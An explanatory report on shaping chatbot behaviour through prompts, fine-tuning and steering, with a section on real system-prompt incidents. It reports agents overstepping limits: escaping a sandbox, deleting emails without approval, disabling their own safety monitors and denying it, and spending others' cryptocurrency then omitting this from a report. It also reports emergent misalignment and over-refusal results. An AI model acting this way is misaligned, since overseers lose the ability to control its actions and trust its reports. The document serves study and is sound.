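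Layout made little difference to this collapse. Eliav wrote the same rules as headed lists, plain lines, flowing prose and tables, and none of these formats prevented it at 80 rules. At 160 rules, moving the rules from the user's message to the system prompt helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth. The designer will probably gain more by cutting rules than by formatting them. Whenever she adds a rule, she should rerun her saved tests of the old ones.

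### Finding facts in a long document

With a long document, a model has to find facts as well as follow instructions. For a second experiment, Eliav invented a world of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. He gave the models between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of this material, as far as their context windows allowed, and asked about details such as who discovered a certain star system.

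Recall stayed almost perfect up to somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens (roughly 50,000 to 100,000 English words), depending on the model, and then fell sharply. The drop could come well before the advertised limit of the context window. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 percentage points between the best and worst layouts, but no layout was best for every model.

Even as the text grew, the models never made up an answer to any of the 5,760 questions about details it didn't give. Close to their limits, they declined to answer in 79% to 90% of cases. This is reassuring, but every name in the invented world was unique, which makes a missing entry easier to recognise than it would be among many similar ones.

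The curator's list for a single gallery is far shorter than this. If the museum uploaded its whole catalogue, the guide might tell a child that it doesn't know about a coffin even though the coffin's entry is in its context window. The designer could test for this by asking about the same twenty objects with the short list and then with the full catalogue.

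## What does training change that a prompt does not?

A prompt is only part of the text in the context window, so a persistent child or a long conversation can weaken the museum guide's instructions. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the behaviour no longer depends on a prompt. Activation steering changes the model's internal signals and needs no extra text either. But both methods have side effects, and the exhibition designer can't use either without help.

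### Three ways to change the same model

*An Introduction to Character Training*, an RLHF Book lecture for people who train models, lists prompting, steering and training in order of increasing effect and effort. It describes prompting as surprisingly effective but "not stable". However, a single ranking leaves out many differences between the methods. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares them on eight criteria, including reliability, side effects, cost and reversibility. The table below uses similar criteria.

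| | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Lasts while the text is in the window, but can fade or give way to a user's request | Carries over to every conversation, but can weaken in unfamiliar kinds of task | Lasts while the software applies it |
| Precision | Can ask for exact words | Fairly consistent on the trained trait, but may change related traits | Good for broad traits, poor for exact wording |
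| Generalisation | Good at using stated facts in new ways | Good at more of what it was taught, weaker at reversing facts | Mixed |
| Side effects | Usually end when someone removes the text | Can affect unrelated answers | Too strong a push makes answers incoherent |
| Cost | Little at the start, then some for every answer | Data, computing and staff time at the start | Little computing, but each trait needs tuning |
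| Reversibility | Delete the text | Go back to a saved copy, or remove a separate add-on | Switch it off |
| Who can use it | Anyone who can type | People who can train the model | People with access to the model's internals |

The comparison of costs depends on how much people use the product. If training costs F, a prompt has P tokens and each token costs c, the cost of the prompt reaches the cost of training after

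N = F / (P × c)

answers. Suppose training costs $500 and a million tokens cost $1. The guide's prompt of about 100 tokens would then take 5 million answers to cost as much, or nearly seven years at 2,000 answers a day. A prompt of 20,000 tokens would get there in under two weeks. The figures are invented, and the formula leaves out staff time and any difference in the price of running the two models.

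Fine-tuning is easier to undo if a team uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Removing the extra weights restores the original model.

Steering is easy to switch off but awkward to set up. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that engineers usually choose how strongly to steer by generating hundreds of sample answers. Whatever strength they choose, steering every token can still make the answers worse. Bao and colleagues propose learning the strength during training and steering only a few prompt tokens, which preserved more of the model's general ability in their tests.

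### Training a character from ten sentences

AI companies train their assistants to have a certain character, but they don't publish the full method. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released what they describe as the first open version. They trained three small models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion), to take on 11 personas, one at a time. Eight personas mostly concerned manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three concerned values. One was loving, one put human flourishing first, and one was "misaligned", meaning it hid harmful advice behind a helpful manner.

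The training had three steps:

1. **Write a constitution.** This is a list of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous one includes statements about teasing the user gently and joking about its own mistakes.
2. **Learn from a prompted teacher.** A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of questions with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answered the same questions without it. Training then made the small model favour the teacher's answers over its own.
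3. **Learn from its own reflections.** The newly trained model wrote 10,000 texts about itself, such as diary entries and encyclopedia-style biographies. It also held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained it on this material.

The second step uses direct preference optimisation. For each answer, let r be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. The main part of the quantity that training reduces is

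loss = −log σ(0.1 × [log r(teacher's answer) − log r(model's own answer)])

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the teacher's answer becomes more likely relative to the model's own. Other terms discourage large changes and keep up the probability of the teacher's answers.

The reflections add details that aren't in the constitution. For example, the nonchalant Llama wrote a biography in which its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The reflections also seem to change habits that the second step doesn't. When the researchers asked the original Llama for a haiku, it kept writing about winter and moonlight. The humorous version still wrote about snow after the second step, but after the third it compared its thoughts to popcorn. The researchers present this single example as an anecdote.

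### Telling the model to drop the act

To test how robust the personas were, Maiya and colleagues gave each model 500 questions with an added instruction to stop role-playing or answer neutrally. They used eight such instructions. A separate classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas had produced each answer. If the model went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, these predictions would usually be wrong.

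Personas set by a system prompt were the easiest to break. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Training gave the best results on average, and it worked better with reflections than without them.

But the eight instructions differ in what they request. One is to respond in the way that "feels most like you", which a model trained to be sarcastic can follow by being sarcastic, since sarcasm is now its default. Another is a polite, reasonable request for a neutral tone, which the model ignores if it stays sarcastic. The average therefore combines persistence with disobedience. A museum would want its guide to stay gentle even if a bored child tries to talk it out of that manner, but to speak more plainly if a teacher asks.

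A second test measured what the reflections added. The original model answered a question in its usual manner, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more." The reflections raised the F1 score, which is 1 if the classifier is always right, from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma. Without them, the models more often returned to the ordinary manner of the earlier answer. The test didn't include prompted or steered personas.

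A model judge also rated the trained models as more coherent in most comparisons. It preferred the trained model's answers to the prompted model's 89% of the time for Llama and 93% for Qwen. The figure for Gemma was 57%, too close to half to show a clear difference. The judge preferred the trained models to steered ones 78% to 94% of the time. But the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also been the teacher, so it may have preferred answers that resembled its own.

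The researchers tuned the strength of steering by hand, settling on 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. They rightly count this tuning as a drawback of steering, but better settings might also have narrowed the gap.

Maiya and colleagues conclude that training did little harm to general ability except in the misaligned persona, but their results are mixed. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common false beliefs, Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and to 47.4% with the loving one, both well outside the margin of error. The same two versions gained more than ten points on another test.

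The researchers tested their own method on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. One works at Anthropic, which trains the character of its own models. Another, Lambert, writes in *Opening the black box of character training* (2025) that being first matters for his career and that the evaluation is "the best we can do for now".

### Outside checks on the trained personas

*Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used the researchers' released models to repeat the measurement with ten of the personas. In ordinary chat, the classifier did about as well as before, scoring 0.86 to 0.94. The same models then acted as agents, calling tools to complete a task and sending an email at the end. On those emails, the classifier's scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. Guessing would score about 0.09, so some of the character carried over, but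 much of it did not.

The classifier was trained on chat answers and may have been less accurate on emails, but a further test suggests that this isn't the main reason for the drop. When the models only drafted the email, without tools or instructions for using them, much of the character came back. It's also debatable how much of the drop is a fault, since someone who asks a sarcastic assistant to write to a client may be glad to get a polite email.

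Another check looked at traits that nobody had meant to change. *Side Effects of Character Training*, a preprint with anonymous authors, took the 11 trained versions of Qwen and judged each one against all 11 constitutions. It did the same for the original Qwen with each constitution in its system prompt. Models compared pairs of answers to moral dilemmas, and the researchers turned the results into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On their version of the scale, a gain of g points multiplies a model's underlying score by

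10^(g / 400)

On average, training raised a model's rating on its own constitution by 156 points, which multiplies the score by about 2.5. Prompting was less consistent, working well for humour and sarcasm but hardly at all for the mathematical persona, whose rating fell 26 points with a prompt and rose 223 with training.

The most worrying side effect came from training a model to be sarcastic. That model gained 140 points on the misaligned constitution, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned, even though the sarcastic constitution contains no instruction to cause harm. The link between sarcasm and misalignment disappeared when the sarcastic constitution was used as a prompt instead, apparently because the judges saw the prompted sarcasm as an obvious performance.

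Averaged over all the traits, the researchers found that prompting had somewhat larger side effects than training. But a designer who sees the problem can remove the prompt. Training Qwen on each of the constitutions except the one about goodness, including the loving one, also lowered its goodness score.

The researchers then combined the two methods by giving loving, sarcastic and misaligned prompts to models trained to have those characters. A loving prompt undid most of the misaligned model's bad behaviour, while a misaligned prompt had little effect on the loving model. This is good news if it holds for other models, but the study covers only one small model. It also uses other models as judges, and some of them may judge misalignment poorly because they are misaligned themselves.

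### How hard the default is to override

Training gives a modern chatbot a character that every later prompt works with or against. A model told to play a six-year-old may still answer "1,538 degrees Celsius" when asked for the melting point of iron. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that a model can follow complicated instructions and still have trouble being unhelpful.

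In one test, five open models solved school maths problems while playing a student who is bad at maths. Qwen 2.5, with 14 billion weights, still got 91% right, compared with 92.5% when it played a good student. The difficulty of playing a weak student varied a lot between models. In that role, Llama 3.1 got 43% right, and Olmo 3.1, with 32 billion weights, got only 19%.

In another test, Dong and colleagues told the models to answer questions in one field, such as medicine, and refuse all others. The models refused 18% to 66% of ordinary off-topic questions. They refused fewer than half of the questions designed to get around the rule, and Llama refused only 1.4% of them. The models that McCauley and colleagues tested kept to a permitted topic far more often, but Dong and colleagues used older, mostly smaller models and different questions, so the two results needn't contradict each other.

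In a test closer to the museum's problem, models had to write like people aged 6, 12, 18 and 25. The reading level of their text missed the target by 1.7 to 3.4 school grades on average. The designer's rule about "words a seven-year-old knows" may therefore work only partly, and rewording it may not help much.

Dong and colleagues propose a way to strengthen a prompt without training. The software runs the model twice at each step, once with the special system prompt and once with an ordinary one such as "You are a helpful assistant." Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible token a score. The new score is

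score with the special prompt + α × (score with the special prompt − score with the ordinary prompt)

Suppose the model scores "1,538" at 5 and "really" (as in "really hot") at 4 with the child persona, but at 7 and 2 with the ordinary prompt. If these were the only options, the model would choose the number 73% of the time with the persona alone. With α at 1, the scores become 3 and 6, and the model would choose the number 5% of the time.

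With α at 2, the 14-billion-weight Qwen got only 11% of the maths problems right as the weak student, but its score as the good student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%. In the off-topic test, a stronger prompt made the models refuse more questions, both off-topic and permitted. Dong and colleagues describe acceptance of permitted questions as stable, but their figures show that it fell in all five models. With α at 1, Llama refused 61% of ordinary off-topic questions, up from 18%, and accepted 73% of permitted ones, down from 99%. The method also needs access to the model's scores for each token, so the designer couldn't use it in a custom chatbot.

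### Facts in the window and patterns in the weights

So far, training has looked stronger than prompting, though less selective. For using new information, the order can be reversed.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either by fine-tuning the model on them or by putting them in its context window. In one set, a sentence might state that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, and the test asked who directed that film. The model was nearly always right when the facts were in its context window, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

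Despite that failure, the fine-tuned model had learned which names tend to be answers. It had to choose between four names, so guessing would have been right about 25% of the time. It scored lower than that because it tended to pick names that had come at the end of sentences in its training, even when they were wrong.

The differences were smaller on other sets. Putting the text in the context window worked modestly better than fine-tuning when the model had to reverse comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and much better when it had to combine two statements to reach a third. In a larger set, with 110 linked categories of animals and objects, the fine-tuned model did reverse some facts, probably because related facts pointed to the same answer. Neither method worked well for categories with only one fact in the training text.

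Lampinen and colleagues also narrowed the gap by having a model read the facts in its context window, write down what followed from them, and add those conclusions to the training text. Fine-tuning on this expanded text often worked as well as putting the facts in the context window, or better.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues got a different result with a different task in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). They invented small languages of meaningless tokens, with rules for which sequences are allowed. Many of the rules offer two equally likely options. A sequence that takes 23 such choices has a probability of 0.5²³, about one in 8 million, so memorising examples is of little use.

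They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 sequences, either through training or in the context window. They then tested whether each model assigned higher probability to new, correct sequences than to incorrect ones that differed by a few tokens. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct sequence gets a better score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

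Fine-tuning worked better than learning from examples in the prompt on new sequences from the same language, although a few models did nearly as well with the prompt. On other languages, the two methods performed equally well, and both worked only if the language was similar to the one taught. Learning from the prompt also depended heavily on the model and on which tokens made up the language, while fine-tuning gave similar results across models and tokens.

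Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the disagreement. In the first study, a model has to use one particular fact in a new direction. If the sentence stating the fact is in the context window, the model can use attention to retrieve it from either end. Training on the sentence mostly makes its words more probable in their original order. In the second study, no single example contains the answer, so the model has to learn regularities spread over hundreds of sequences, and repeated passes of training work well for that. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

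Some older studies disagree because they compared fine-tuning and prompting under unequal conditions. Ghosh and colleagues point to comparisons that gave each method a different number of examples, used models of different sizes, or trained for only a single pass. In their own tests, they gave both methods the same examples and chose the best settings for each. On an ordinary language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning did better on both familiar and unfamiliar material. The equal result for unfamiliar languages may therefore not apply to everyday text.

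The two studies suggest that the museum should keep the curator's list in the context window, where the curator can also correct it. If the firm trained the guide on the list instead, a child who asks "Which coffin is empty?" might get the wrong answer, even though the list says that the painted coffin is empty. A steady way of speaking to children is a better candidate for training because it is more like a pattern.

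### Turning a prompt into training

A team can also write a prompt first and then train its effect into the weights. This is called context distillation. The model answers many questions with the prompt in its window, and training then teaches it to give the same answers without the prompt. If θ stands for the old weights and θ′ for the new ones, the aim is

p(answer | question; θ′) ≈ p(answer | prompt, question; θ)

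Open Character Training does this in its second step, except that the prompted answers come from a different model, the teacher. The training data leaves out the teacher's system prompt, so the small model is trained on the teacher's behaviour without the instructions. *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, a blog post about repeating the method, traces context distillation to work at Anthropic in 2021. The blogger trained a model on dialogues, half of which had no prompt, and 84% of its test answers then kept the character without one. This was a single informal trial, but the result fits the larger study.

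Distillation copies what the prompted model did, whether or not the author of the prompt wanted it. If the museum distilled its guide, the new weights would make the model more likely to give short answers in simple words, but also to use the phrase "Look for" and perhaps to mention the sleeping bag. At present, if a sample answer causes trouble, the designer can delete it from the prompt. After distillation, the firm would have to change the training answers and train again.

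### When a narrow fault spreads

Emergent misalignment, in which a narrow fault spreads to unrelated answers, first appeared in fine-tuned models. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Maiya and colleagues quote one of these models, a version of GPT-4o. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested that she have him killed and think of it as self-care.

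*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) lists other narrow subjects that have had the same effect, including bad medical advice and risky investments. Bad examples in the context window have this effect only while they are there, but a fine-tuned model still has the fault in new conversations. One proposed explanation is that training can more easily make a model bad in general than make it bad in one subject and good in all the others.

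A sentence of plain language can limit the unwanted habits a model learns in training. Suppose the museum wants to train its AI guide on answers by a popular volunteer who types everything in capital letters. Ordinary training would teach the guide both her charm and her capitals. In inoculation prompting, the engineers add an instruction such as "You always capitalize your responses" to every training example, then leave it out when visitors use the guide.

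The instruction probably has this effect because it already makes the capitals likely. Training reduces −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training answer. If a model would use capitals 1% of the time, that part of the loss is 4.6. If the instruction raises this to 90%, the loss is only 0.1, which leaves little for training to reduce by changing what the model does without the instruction. The instruction doesn't make the charm more likely, so the model still has to learn it.

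Kwon and colleagues used the same method against emergent misalignment. They trained two Qwen models on bad advice in five fields, with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant." in front of every example. After training, the smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time when they put the line back. So the training had made the bad behaviour rare by default without removing it.

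Part of that 48.1% may come from the model simply following a request for malice. Milder prompts are more informative, and those for risky advice or unusual tips also brought back some of the behaviour. In earlier work by Tan and colleagues, even "You write secure code" could bring it back, although that sounds like the opposite of the original instruction.

To find out which prompts would have this effect, Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal signals just before its answer under each prompt with the average signals from training. The closer the match, the more often the bad behaviour returned. For the smaller model, the rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. Similarity between the texts of the prompts gave a correlation of only 0.67. In a separate test with capital letters, the correlation was 0.90 for the signals and −0.24 for the texts,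 so similar wording did not predict the effect there.

These correlations come from two models in one family, and the researchers chose the layer of the network where the correlation was highest. They don't show that similar signals cause the behaviour to return. But the finding matters for anyone testing an inoculated model, because a good score with no system prompt is weak evidence of how the model will behave under a customer's prompt, and reading that prompt may not reveal the danger.

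### Plain language that reaches the weights

A constitution, an inoculation line and the prompt behind a distilled model are all written in ordinary language, so the exhibition designer could write any of them. A constitution for her guide might include "I never make a child feel silly for asking" and "I say plainly when I don't know."

One sentence in a constitution can have a large effect. The misaligned constitution includes a line about giving advice that sounds helpful but may mislead. The teacher followed it and put errors in its answers to factual questions, and the small models learned from those answers. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67% to 54%. Maiya and colleagues think the line probably caused the drop. They wrote it on purpose, but a sentence written carelessly would go through the same steps.

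Lambert says that giving a model a character is easy, but making sure the training data matches what the designer intended is hard. The designer would therefore need to see results and revise her text, as she does with a prompt, but each attempt now takes a training run. Maiya and colleagues developed a test that shows how a constitution has changed a model. They told the model to choose one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and to answer in that manner without naming the trait. A judge then inferred the choice from the answer. They repeated this 25,000 times with pairs from a list of about 150 traits to see which ones the model had come to prefer. The flourishing and loving constitutions both made models less arrogant, but the loving one also made them gentler, while the flourishing one made them more concerned with ethics.

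Training on the loving constitution also made the three models more alike. The average rank correlation between their preferences rose from 0.44 to 0.87. The same page of text might therefore give the museum a similar character on another small model, though the firm would have to repeat the training.

The designer still can't do any of this alone. Someone has to choose the questions, run the teacher model, train on several million tokens for each persona, and decide whether the result is fit to release. With a closed model, the company that owns it also decides whether customers may train it at all. At each of these points, an engineer can change what the model learns from her sentences. She can ask to read a sample of the training answers before the run starts, when a frightening comparison is still easy to remove.

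## Can a written instruction serve as a safeguard?

The museum guide's system prompt includes the line "Never ask for a child's name, school or address." Like every rule in the prompt, it makes the unwanted answer less likely but doesn't rule it out. A safeguard has to prevent or limit harm when something else goes wrong, such as when a model misreads a rule or a child persuades it to ignore one. Companies rely partly on written instructions for this, and since 2025 several have had to explain publicly how an instruction caused harm, failed to prevent it or helped to contain it.

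### Two Grok incidents with different causes

People on the social network X can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. On 14 May 2025, Grok started answering questions on unrelated subjects, such as business software, with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, bypassing the company's review of prompt edits. The changed prompt required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

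xAI didn't name the person or release the added text. Grok blamed a "rogue employee" in its replies to users, but that isn't evidence. A model has no record of who edits its prompt, so it can build such an answer only from its training and whatever is in its context window.

The May incident happened because Grok followed its prompt and xAI had too little control over who could edit it. xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and to publish its prompts on GitHub, a website where people share code.

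Less than two months later, in July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), a study of system prompts, attributes this to "unauthorized changes". However, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the prompt accidentally included an outdated instruction.

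xAI's own explanation, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), supports The Decoder. Late on 7 July, an update to software that runs before the model added a set of abandoned instructions to Grok's prompt. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI's explanation doesn't mention an unauthorised edit, which was the cause in May.

xAI then experimented with the added instructions to find out which ones mattered, and blamed three. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third asked for engaging, human-sounding replies. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its other values and to reinforce the views already in a thread, including hate speech.

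A reviewer could easily approve the instruction about tone, which might suit a customer-service chatbot. The instruction became dangerous when the other text in the context window came from extremists. xAI published no test results with its explanation, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed or whether another model would have behaved the same way. But the case is a good reason to test a prompt with the worst text likely to appear alongside it.

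### A prompt edit as an emergency repair

The prompt played a different role in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. Together, the changes weakened the reward that had limited flattery. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the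 update anyway.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt, and it says the edit quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. A prompt edit is useful in an emergency because it requires no new training. But OpenAI published no measurement of this edit's effect, and the rollback began so soon that nobody can tell how well the edit would have worked on its own.

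OpenAI's later account identifies training as the source of the flattery and is more detailed than the early accounts, some of which blamed the system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects. That message may have contributed. Willison also compared the old and new system prompts, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. Such a comparison shows how the prompt changed, but it can miss the main cause if it lies in the model's weights.

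OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. The Model Spec guides training and isn't a system prompt, but both describe how a company wants its model to behave, not how it actually behaves.

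### Agents that went beyond their instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test of an agent built to work alone for long periods. The task came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the agent to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat app. The contest's instructions are to submit results on GitHub, and the agent did that instead.

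This is partly a conflict between instructions from different sources, which models sometimes resolve wrongly. But the agent also had to get out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access, and spent an hour finding a flaw in it. Earlier models had given up on the submission. So the restriction to Slack had held partly because those models weren't persistent enough to get around the sandbox. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

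An instruction can also drop out of the context window. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete but take no action until she approved. This instruction had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction apparently disappeared when the software condensed the text to fit the window. The agent began deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

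Afterwards, the agent replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it. That reply is poor evidence of why it broke the rule, because she had just repeated the rule in her question. OpenAI found a similar weakness in its own models, which retained instructions less well during long runs until it trained them to do better.

Sometimes an agent applies a rule too broadly. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* describes a coding job on 3 October 2026 in which an agent was told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. It took this as permission to switch off safety alerts meant for the company's security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then denied it. OpenAI doesn't know whether the models were following instructions overzealously or tend to evade monitoring.

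A model may also decide that permission isn't necessary. In June 2026, an OpenAI research model needed cryptocurrency for a practice network, where the coins have no real value. It worked out the addresses of accounts with publicly known recovery phrases, found one that held enough coins, reasoned that they were effectively abandoned, and spent some. Its final report left out where the coins came from. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the model had relied on its own view of the likely harm instead of getting the owner's permission. OpenAI didn't discover the incident until 25 September.

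OpenAI trains its models to stay within authorised limits and tests whether they do. It rated GPT-6 Astra better at this than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse in internal tests, and in September 2026 the company shelved the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

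The new version was also better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles while staying within its limits. A prompt that restrained one version may therefore work less well on the next. Jain's comments don't include failure rates or the wording of the limits, so they can't show whether clearer instructions would have helped.

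*AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its agents had, among other things, submitted a federal form against instructions. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent, after its context was reset, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that training to resist prompt injection contributed.

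A list of incidents can't show how often agents overstep, because nobody has published the number of jobs that went well. Researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded their users' authority in 19.2% of several thousand test runs, according to SmarterArticles. That rate depends on the tasks the researchers chose, so the rate in ordinary jobs may differ.

### What real system prompts contain

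Most users never see the instructions behind the chatbots they use. In July 2025, Neumann, Pi and Singh collected 1,309 system prompts, some published by companies and others posted online by people who had extracted them. Of these, 1,107 came from custom GPTs. The researchers first coded 41 prompts by hand, then used software built on language models to find common themes in all of them, and settled on seven topics. The examples in the table come from the museum guide.

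| Topic | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role and identity | Who the AI is supposed to be | "You are the guide to the museum's Ancient Egypt gallery" |
| Capabilities and subject | What it can do and knows about | "Talk only about the objects in this gallery" |
| Communication style | Tone, length and structure | "No more than three short sentences" |
| Compliance, safety and security | Rules against harm | "Never ask for a child's name, school or address" |
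| Deployment and operation | Tools and technical setting | None yet; a line on how to search the object list would count |
| Values and principles | Its general approach | "Be honest about death without making it frightening" |
| Response quality | Accuracy, relevance and thoroughness | None yet; "Say when you don't know" would count |

Role and identity took up more of the text in single-purpose prompts than in prompts for general products. Technical instructions appeared in over 40% of the general prompts and over 20% of the single-purpose ones. The classification shows what prompt writers write about but doesn't measure which instructions work. The sample is also limited to prompts that companies publish or that people extract and share, and extracted text can be hard to verify.

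### What users want to see and change

Neumann and colleagues then surveyed 109 users. Only 11.9% had been completely unaware of system prompts. About 68% definitely wanted some transparency about them, and another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as when a chatbot gives medical or legal advice. Users most often wanted this transparency at first use, when the system is updated and whenever they open the settings. Some preferred the full text and others a summary.

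Most participants (78.9%) wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8.3% wanted to edit it freely. Setting preferences and picking from ready-made options were both more popular. One participant wrote, "I do not want to act as a developer for the AI," and doubted they could predict how their changes would affect its answers. That doubt fits the evidence that people often misjudge what a prompt will do.

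The participants used AI often (44% at least daily), and they saw an explanation of system prompts before answering. The survey is therefore weak evidence about occasional users, or about how many people would read a prompt if a company published it.

Nearly all participants saw benefits in system prompts, and safety and accuracy ranked highest among them. One participant who saw no risks argued that prompts reduce risk when done correctly. A parent who reads the museum's line about addresses might likewise assume that the guide can't ask for an address.

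### Published prompts as evidence of safety

In *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) argue that a prompt shows how a developer wants a model to behave, but only the model's outputs can show whether it does. An instruction's effect varies with the model and the surrounding text, and changing the system prompt can make a model refuse more requests without making it better at telling harmful ones from harmless ones. A regulator who approves a prompt for its wording may not notice that the model doesn't follow it.

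A company could also game such a review by publishing a reassuring prompt while fine-tuning the model to behave differently. Even an honest company has to decide what its words mean. People disagree, for example, about whether an instruction to be "truth-seeking" requires the model to cite sources, admit uncertainty or reject a false premise in the question.

Companies still have good reasons to publish system prompts. Teachers and parents can understand a system prompt, unlike a model's weights. They might notice that the museum guide's prompt has no rule for a child who mentions being hurt at home, and suggest one. A dated record of changes to the prompt also helps outsiders hold a company to account.

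Grok's published prompts show both the value and the limits of a public record. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues list edits from the week after the July incident. On 9 July, xAI deleted a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Three days later it added a similar line. On 15 July it added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. Anyone could see how quickly xAI was changing the instructions. But xAI later blamed three other lines for the incident, so a reader relying on the record could have suspected the wrong one. A published file may also omit instructions that other software adds later.

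The main objection to publishing a prompt is that attackers learn which rules to get around. In the survey, 72.5% of participants accepted security risk as a valid argument against publishing, though most still wanted transparency. Secrecy is unreliable protection anyway, because users have repeatedly extracted hidden prompts. The museum shouldn't put a password or a child's details in the prompt, whether or not it plans to publish the prompt.

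Neumann, Sargeant and Singh want the record to include each version, the reason for the change, who approved it and the settings in use. They also want tests of the prompt's effects, covering both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, repeated after every update. The text of the museum's prompt would show only that the designer had told the guide to send children to staff when unsure. An entry in the record might add that frightening answers fell from 6% to 4%, while refusals of harmless questions rose from 3% to 9%.

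### What the US federal order requires

US federal policy on system prompts applies to government purchases. Under Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, federal agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them.

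The order directs the White House budget office to write guidance that lets vendors show such judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. It doesn't require companies to publish their prompts, and it doesn't treat a well-written prompt as proof that a model is truthful.

### Safeguards that don't rely on the model's obedience

A language model only produces text. When an agent deletes an email, the model writes a request in a set format, and ordinary software carries it out. That software can block a request, whatever instructions or arguments led the model to make it.

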